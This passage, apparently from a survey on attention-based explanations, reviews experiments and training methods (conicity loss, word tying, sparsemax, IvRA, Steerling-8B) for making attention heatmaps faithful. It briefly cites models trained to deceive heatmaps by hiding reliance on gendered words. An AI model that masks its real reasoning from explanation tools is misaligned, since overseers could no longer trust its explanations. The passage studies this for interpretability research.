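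Pafla and colleagues suggest that participants checked whether the highlights matched their own sense of what was relevant, and they warn of "explanation confirmation bias". A heatmap that highlights sensible words then makes a wrong answer more believable. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and recommends that systems make users ask why a recommendation might be wrong before accepting it.

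## Tasks and training methods that make weights more explanatory

When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention weights, the model's answers about bAbI stories got much worse, but its classifications of film reviews hardly changed. They attribute the difference to what the weights depend on in each task. If they are right, attention heatmaps are more trustworthy for some tasks than for others. Other researchers have tried to make the weights more trustworthy by changing the model or its training.

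### One text or two

In a recurrent classifier that reads a single text, the attention score of a hidden state depends only on that state and on learned parameters that are the same for every text. Vashishth and colleagues point out that attention then works like a gate, which multiplies each part of a signal by a number computed from the signal itself, and argue that such weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. If the task has two texts, such as a story and a question, the score also depends on the second text. In translation, it also depends on the decoder's current state. The weight can then reflect how well an input word matches the second text or the decoder's state.

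To test this, they made the weights uniform or shuffled them. The table shows accuracy, or BLEU for translation, and the points lost with each change.

| Data | Learned weights | Uniform in training and use | Uniform in use only | Shuffled in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
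| SNLI sentence pairs | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translation, News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Part of this huge contrast comes from the design of the models for two texts. Their output layer receives only a weighted average of the first text's hidden states, so the second text can affect the answer only through the weights. With uniform weights, the SNLI model gets no information about the second sentence, and its accuracy falls to 33.9 per cent, about the same as guessing among three answers.

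The attention weights are therefore indispensable in these models, but the words with the largest weights need not be the reasons for the answer. On SNLI, the output layer has to infer how the two sentences are related from how the weights are distributed over the first sentence, so the weights themselves carry information, much as they do in a combinatorial shortcut. Heatmaps are better supported as explanations in question answering. Mohankumar and colleagues found that ordinary recurrent models tend to attend to the answer words in the passage, and that erasing the hidden states of those words soon changes the answer.

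The gate also doesn't explain why altering the weights does little harm, since a gate can have a large effect. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) shuffled the attention weights of classifiers that read a single text. With scaled dot-product attention, shuffling lowered the F1 score by 3.8 points on AG News and by 36.8 on the hockey-or-baseball posts. On the diabetes summaries, every change they made to the weights reduced F1 to zero. So even among single-text tasks, the weights matter much more in some than in others.

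How well attention weights explain a model's output also varies within a task. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) searched for altered weights that would leave a translated word unchanged. For the token that ends a sentence, the search succeeded in 94 per cent of cases. The paper suggests that special hidden units keep track of the translation's length, and it advises against using attention to explain why a translation stopped too early.

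In transformers, attention weights matter even for tasks with a single text. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a translation transformer, and performance dropped substantially on all three types of task. The comparison with a gate fails here because the queries in self-attention come from the text itself. The result shows that these transformers depend on their attention patterns, but because the shuffling affected whole layers, it doesn't show that a heatmap of any particular head explains an output.

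### Keeping hidden states apart

Developers can rarely choose the task, but they can change the model. Ordinary joint training rewards only correct predictions, so most remedies add a second term to the loss that rewards some property of a good explanation.

Mohankumar and colleagues wanted the hidden states of a recurrent network to differ from one another, so that moving the weights would change the average. They added the states' conicity, a measure of how closely the vectors point the same way, to the loss:

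$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{conicity}(h_1, \dots, h_n)$$

They also built a stricter version that subtracts from each hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier states, so that each new state is perpendicular to that mean.

As intended, the added term made the states more diverse. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, the value for vectors pointing in random directions. The next table compares an ordinary LSTM with the one trained for diversity and gives the accuracy of a simple network that processes each word separately. The correlations are between attention weights and gradients.

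| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diverse | Accuracy, separate words | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.29 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 92.85 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 75.35 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Quora paraphrases | 78.74 | 78.40 | 77.78 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
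| CNN questions | 63.07 | 58.19 | 37.40 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell only slightly except on the CNN questions, where the stricter version did even worse, at 54.30. Agreement with gradients rose on most datasets but fell on SNLI. Even the ordinary LSTM showed far higher agreement than in Jain and Wallace's experiments, partly because Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which depends less on the relative ranking of the many words with tiny weights.

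They ran two further tests of faithfulness. Shuffling the weights now changed the outputs significantly. When they erased hidden states in order, starting from the largest weight, the decision on several datasets changed after a much smaller share had been erased. The shuffling result follows almost directly from the design, since averages of very different vectors depend heavily on the weights. The erasure test is better evidence because it checks how the weights rank the hidden states.

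The heatmaps also became more plausible. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent, and annotators preferred the new heatmap for 72.3 per cent of the reviews.

On the two sets of film reviews, though, the diverse LSTM was about as accurate as the network that processes words separately. A developer who wants explanations for such a task might do better to use that network, because each of its hidden states contains information about only one word. The network isn't accurate enough for harder tasks. It answered only 42 per cent of the simplest bAbI questions correctly, while the diverse LSTM answered all of them.

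### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Hidden states can differ from one another and still contain information about other words. Tutek and Šnajder therefore tried to keep each state close to its own word. Their most direct method penalises the distance between the hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ of the word at the same position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

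Here $T$ is the length of the text and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In another version, the network must also predict words hidden from it, which encourages it to retain information about individual words. The table shows F1 scores for a BiLSTM with additive attention, and how many points it lost when the researchers shuffled its attention weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary, F1 | Lost by shuffling | Tied, F1 | Lost by shuffling |
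|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Type of anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered performance by at most 1.2 points here and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. Guessing hidden words lowered performance by up to 2.7 points. Attaching the word vector to the hidden state made little difference on most datasets, perhaps because the output layer can ignore the attached part.

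To see what had changed inside the network, Tutek and Šnajder calculated how confident the model would be in its correct prediction if all the attention were on a single word, and averaged this over the words. On AG News, the ordinary model's average was 0.887. Attention to almost any word alone, even "the", would have produced the right topic, because the word's hidden state already contained the prediction. With tying, the average fell to 0.615. Most words were then close to neutral, and only a few were enough to determine the topic.

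This makes it much more likely that a large weight marks a word that matters, but the experiments don't test that directly, because a model that reacts strongly to shuffled weights may still rank its words badly. Tutek and Šnajder describe faithful attention as attention to words that a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility. They call their methods "by no means" foolproof.

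Their results for deeper networks are less encouraging. On IMDB, the drop in performance from shuffling an ordinary model's weights fell from 13.4 points with one recurrent layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. For the tied model, it fell from 43.3 to 41.1 and then 21.3. The effect of guessing hidden words varied erratically with depth. These were preliminary runs, but extra layers evidently give a network more opportunity to spread information between positions.

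### Scores for individual words

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the hidden states alone and added a number for each word in the vocabulary:

$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}\, h_i$$

Each word $x_i$ has a score $s_{x_i}$ that is the same in every text, like the word's weight in a classifier that only counts words. The score lets the model record that "boring" matters for film reviews in general, while the attention weight depends on the context. In the version below, the score is the dot product of the word's vector and another learned vector for the same word.

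Faithfulness was measured by how often the prediction changed after the word that an explanation ranked first was deleted. A heatmap highlights words in the input, so deleting a word tests it more directly than erasing a hidden state does. The figures are averages over five datasets and five encoders, including BERT.

| Ranking of the words | Additive attention, ordinary | With word scores | Dot-product attention, ordinary | With word scores |
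|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the weight | 8.2% | 11.2% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 12.6% |

The word scores improved only the rankings that use gradients, and made a heatmap of the plain weights slightly worse. This makes sense because a word's contribution now depends on $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$, while the heatmap shows only $\alpha_i$. Suppose "boring" has a weight of 0.67 and a word score of 1, while "slow" has a weight of 0.24 and a word score of 3. If their hidden states are of similar size, "slow" contributes slightly more (0.72 against 0.67), but "boring" is still the darkest word in the heatmap. The gradient includes the word score, so it can correct the ranking, but computing it requires a backward pass.

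The effect on accuracy was mostly small and sometimes positive. With dot-product attention, the F1 score on SST rose from 0.76 to 0.80 for a convolutional encoder and fell from 0.91 to 0.85 for BERT.

### Sparser attention

Another idea is to give most words zero weight. Softmax can't do this, but some alternatives can. If the words in "boring slow film" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, one alternative, sparsemax, gives them weights of 1, 0 and 0. The heatmap is easier to read and seems to show exactly which words the model used.

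Meister and colleagues (2021) found that sparse attention does not necessarily produce plausible explanations, according to *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024). It is also doubtful that sparsity makes the weights more faithful. A weight of zero removes a hidden state from the average, but other hidden states may contain information about the same word. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated gender classifier kept working even with no attention on the gendered words. Sparsity would be more informative in a network where each hidden state mainly contains information about its own word.

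### Training on human highlights

If people can mark the words or image regions that justify an answer, a developer can train the model to highlight the same ones. A second term in the loss measures the distance between the model's heatmap and the human one.

Training attention to match the words people highlight, when it succeeds, makes heatmaps more plausible almost by definition, but it is doubtful that this makes attention weights more faithful. Pruthi and colleagues trained their deceptive models with the same type of penalty, and a model trained to attend to highlighted words can still use other words through the same routes as those models.

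An experiment with images had a better result, though not with attention weights. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained image classifiers with masks that outline the object in each picture. By "attention" they mean a Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(H_{\text{out}} - H_{\text{in}})$$

where $H_{\text{in}}$ and $H_{\text{out}}$ are the heatmap's average brightness inside and outside the mask. They trained six networks, including vision transformers, on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. For comparison, they trained the same networks with rough target regions supplied by CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

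The heatmaps moved onto the objects. For one vision transformer on the pet photographs, their overlap with the masks was 80.2 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent when the CLIP targets were used. To test faithfulness, Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels in order of brightness on the heatmap and recorded the model's confidence. They also started from a black image and restored the pixels in the same order. If a heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly during removal and rise quickly during insertion. With the masks, the area under the removal curve was 39 per cent lower than with the CLIP targets, and the area under the insertion curve was 35.3 per cent higher. They report similar trends when comparing the masks with ordinary training.

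Accuracy usually improved over ordinary training. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, rose from 71.9 to 83.8 per cent on the ultrasound scans, although the vision transformer fell from 86.6 to 84.0 per cent on the pet images. Accuracy was about the same as with the CLIP targets, so badly placed heatmaps do not indicate that a classifier is inaccurate.

Supervision probably improved faithfulness here because a Grad-CAM heatmap depends on how the output responds to the network's internal features. Training can change the heatmap only by changing that response. An attention weight has no such link to the output, so the result is weak evidence that supervising attention weights would make them more faithful. Partly blacked-out images also differ from the training data, which can distort both tests.

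In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict from BERT's attention weights which tokens a person would mark as important, without retraining BERT. The network has 16 hidden units and takes 24 numbers for each token from BERT's last layer: the weight from the classification token to that token in each of the 12 heads, and the weight in the opposite direction. To check whether the network generalized, Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third. The table shows how well the selected tokens matched human highlights (F1).

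| Method | Film-review sentences | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Learned from highlights | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The learned combination did best on all three tasks. On grammatical errors, random choice beat every established method, so the learned combination is more fairly compared with random choice's score of 0.387. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked words in much of the training data for two of the tasks, but human annotators checked or produced the test highlights.

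This is evidence of plausibility only. BERT's parameters stay frozen, so the training can't make BERT rely on the highlighted words. It also teaches the small network to leave out any odd cues that BERT does use. Mihaila defends the choice by arguing that removal tests are unreliable and that agreement with people matters most in high-stakes uses. But the small network learned only from cases where BERT was right, which makes it a poor tool for a doctor or judge who needs to catch a model's mistakes.

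### Training for faithfulness

Xie and colleagues put tests of explanations directly into the loss. Their method, IvRA, gives a transformer trainable coefficients for the components of its queries and keys, for its heads and for its layers. These combine the attention weights into one importance score per token. Separate losses then train the model and the scores for four properties:

- Simulatability: a student model that learns from the explanations should reproduce the model's predictions.
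- Comprehensiveness: removing the top-scoring tokens should lower the model's confidence.
- Sufficiency: keeping only those tokens should preserve its confidence.
- Consistency: texts with similar hidden states should get similar explanations.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the two measures of faithfulness. If $p(x)$ is the model's confidence in its prediction for text $x$, and $t$ contains the top-scoring tokens, they are

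$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus t), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(t)$$

so a good explanation has a high value for comprehensiveness and a low one for sufficiency. The next table gives results for ELECTRA, a transformer similar to BERT, on SNLI. The IvRA column shows the better of its softmax and sparsemax versions, with separate training for each property, and the last column shows the accuracy lost from a baseline of 91.2 per cent.

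| Property | Last-layer attention | Integrated gradients | IvRA | Accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.803 | 0.939 | 1.4 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.097 | 0.175 | 0.427 | 3.7 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.679 | 0.566 | 0.220 | 0.9 |
| Consistency (higher is better) | 0.138 | 0.232 | 0.357 | 6.5 |

The approach greatly improves faithfulness, and it gave similar results with GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, so it isn't limited to one transformer. Sparsemax did better on sufficiency and softmax on comprehensiveness, so whether sparse scores help depends on which aspect of faithfulness one measures.

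However, Xie and colleagues test faithfulness with the same measures they train for. A model can score well on comprehensiveness by becoming very sensitive to the loss of whichever tokens it highlights. Its explanation would then be faithful when those tokens are deleted, but might fail when they are replaced with other words. Testing on a measure they didn't train for would make the case stronger.

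The properties also conflict. A model trained for several of them at once did worse on each than a model trained for that property alone, and consistency was the hardest to combine with the others. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, training for consistency lowered accuracy by 10.4 points.

In a separate comparison with human highlights on film reviews, training for simulatability gave the most plausible scores, at 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training for comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, gave 0.62, below the 0.68 of plain averaged attention. Choosing the model with the most human-looking heatmaps would therefore have excluded one trained for faithfulness.

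### Faithfulness conditions from the start

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the two-part loss to training a whole language model, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Training adds several interpretability losses, each with its own weight, to the ordinary loss.

The paper first requires a faithful explanation to predict, within a set tolerance, how the output changes under a specified intervention (agreement). Training must also have prepared the model for that intervention (validity). Ordinary removal tests often fail on validity because the training data may not have included texts with a word blanked out.

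Steerling-8B meets it by learning to fill in hidden tokens, so a text with a masked token is normal input. The importance of token $i$ for an output $y$ is then the change in the output's score $\ell_y$ when a mask replaces the token:

$$\ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

The model also passes its final hidden state through a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, and each output's score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Without the interpretability losses, which keep the concepts close to their labels and prevent the remainder from dominating the score, the sum would still be exact but would explain very little.

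The concept layer reduced performance modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computation, the reduction didn't grow with scale.

None of these explanations uses attention weights, and the paper does not claim that individual heads are understandable, but its conditions can still be applied to an attention heatmap. A single attention weight meets one of them, because it is part of the computation that produces the output. For the heatmap to be faithful, its maker must also specify an intervention whose effect the weights predict, and the model must have been trained with that intervention. Among the attention methods, IvRA comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses expose the model to texts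 with words removed and reward scores that identify the words whose removal affects the output.
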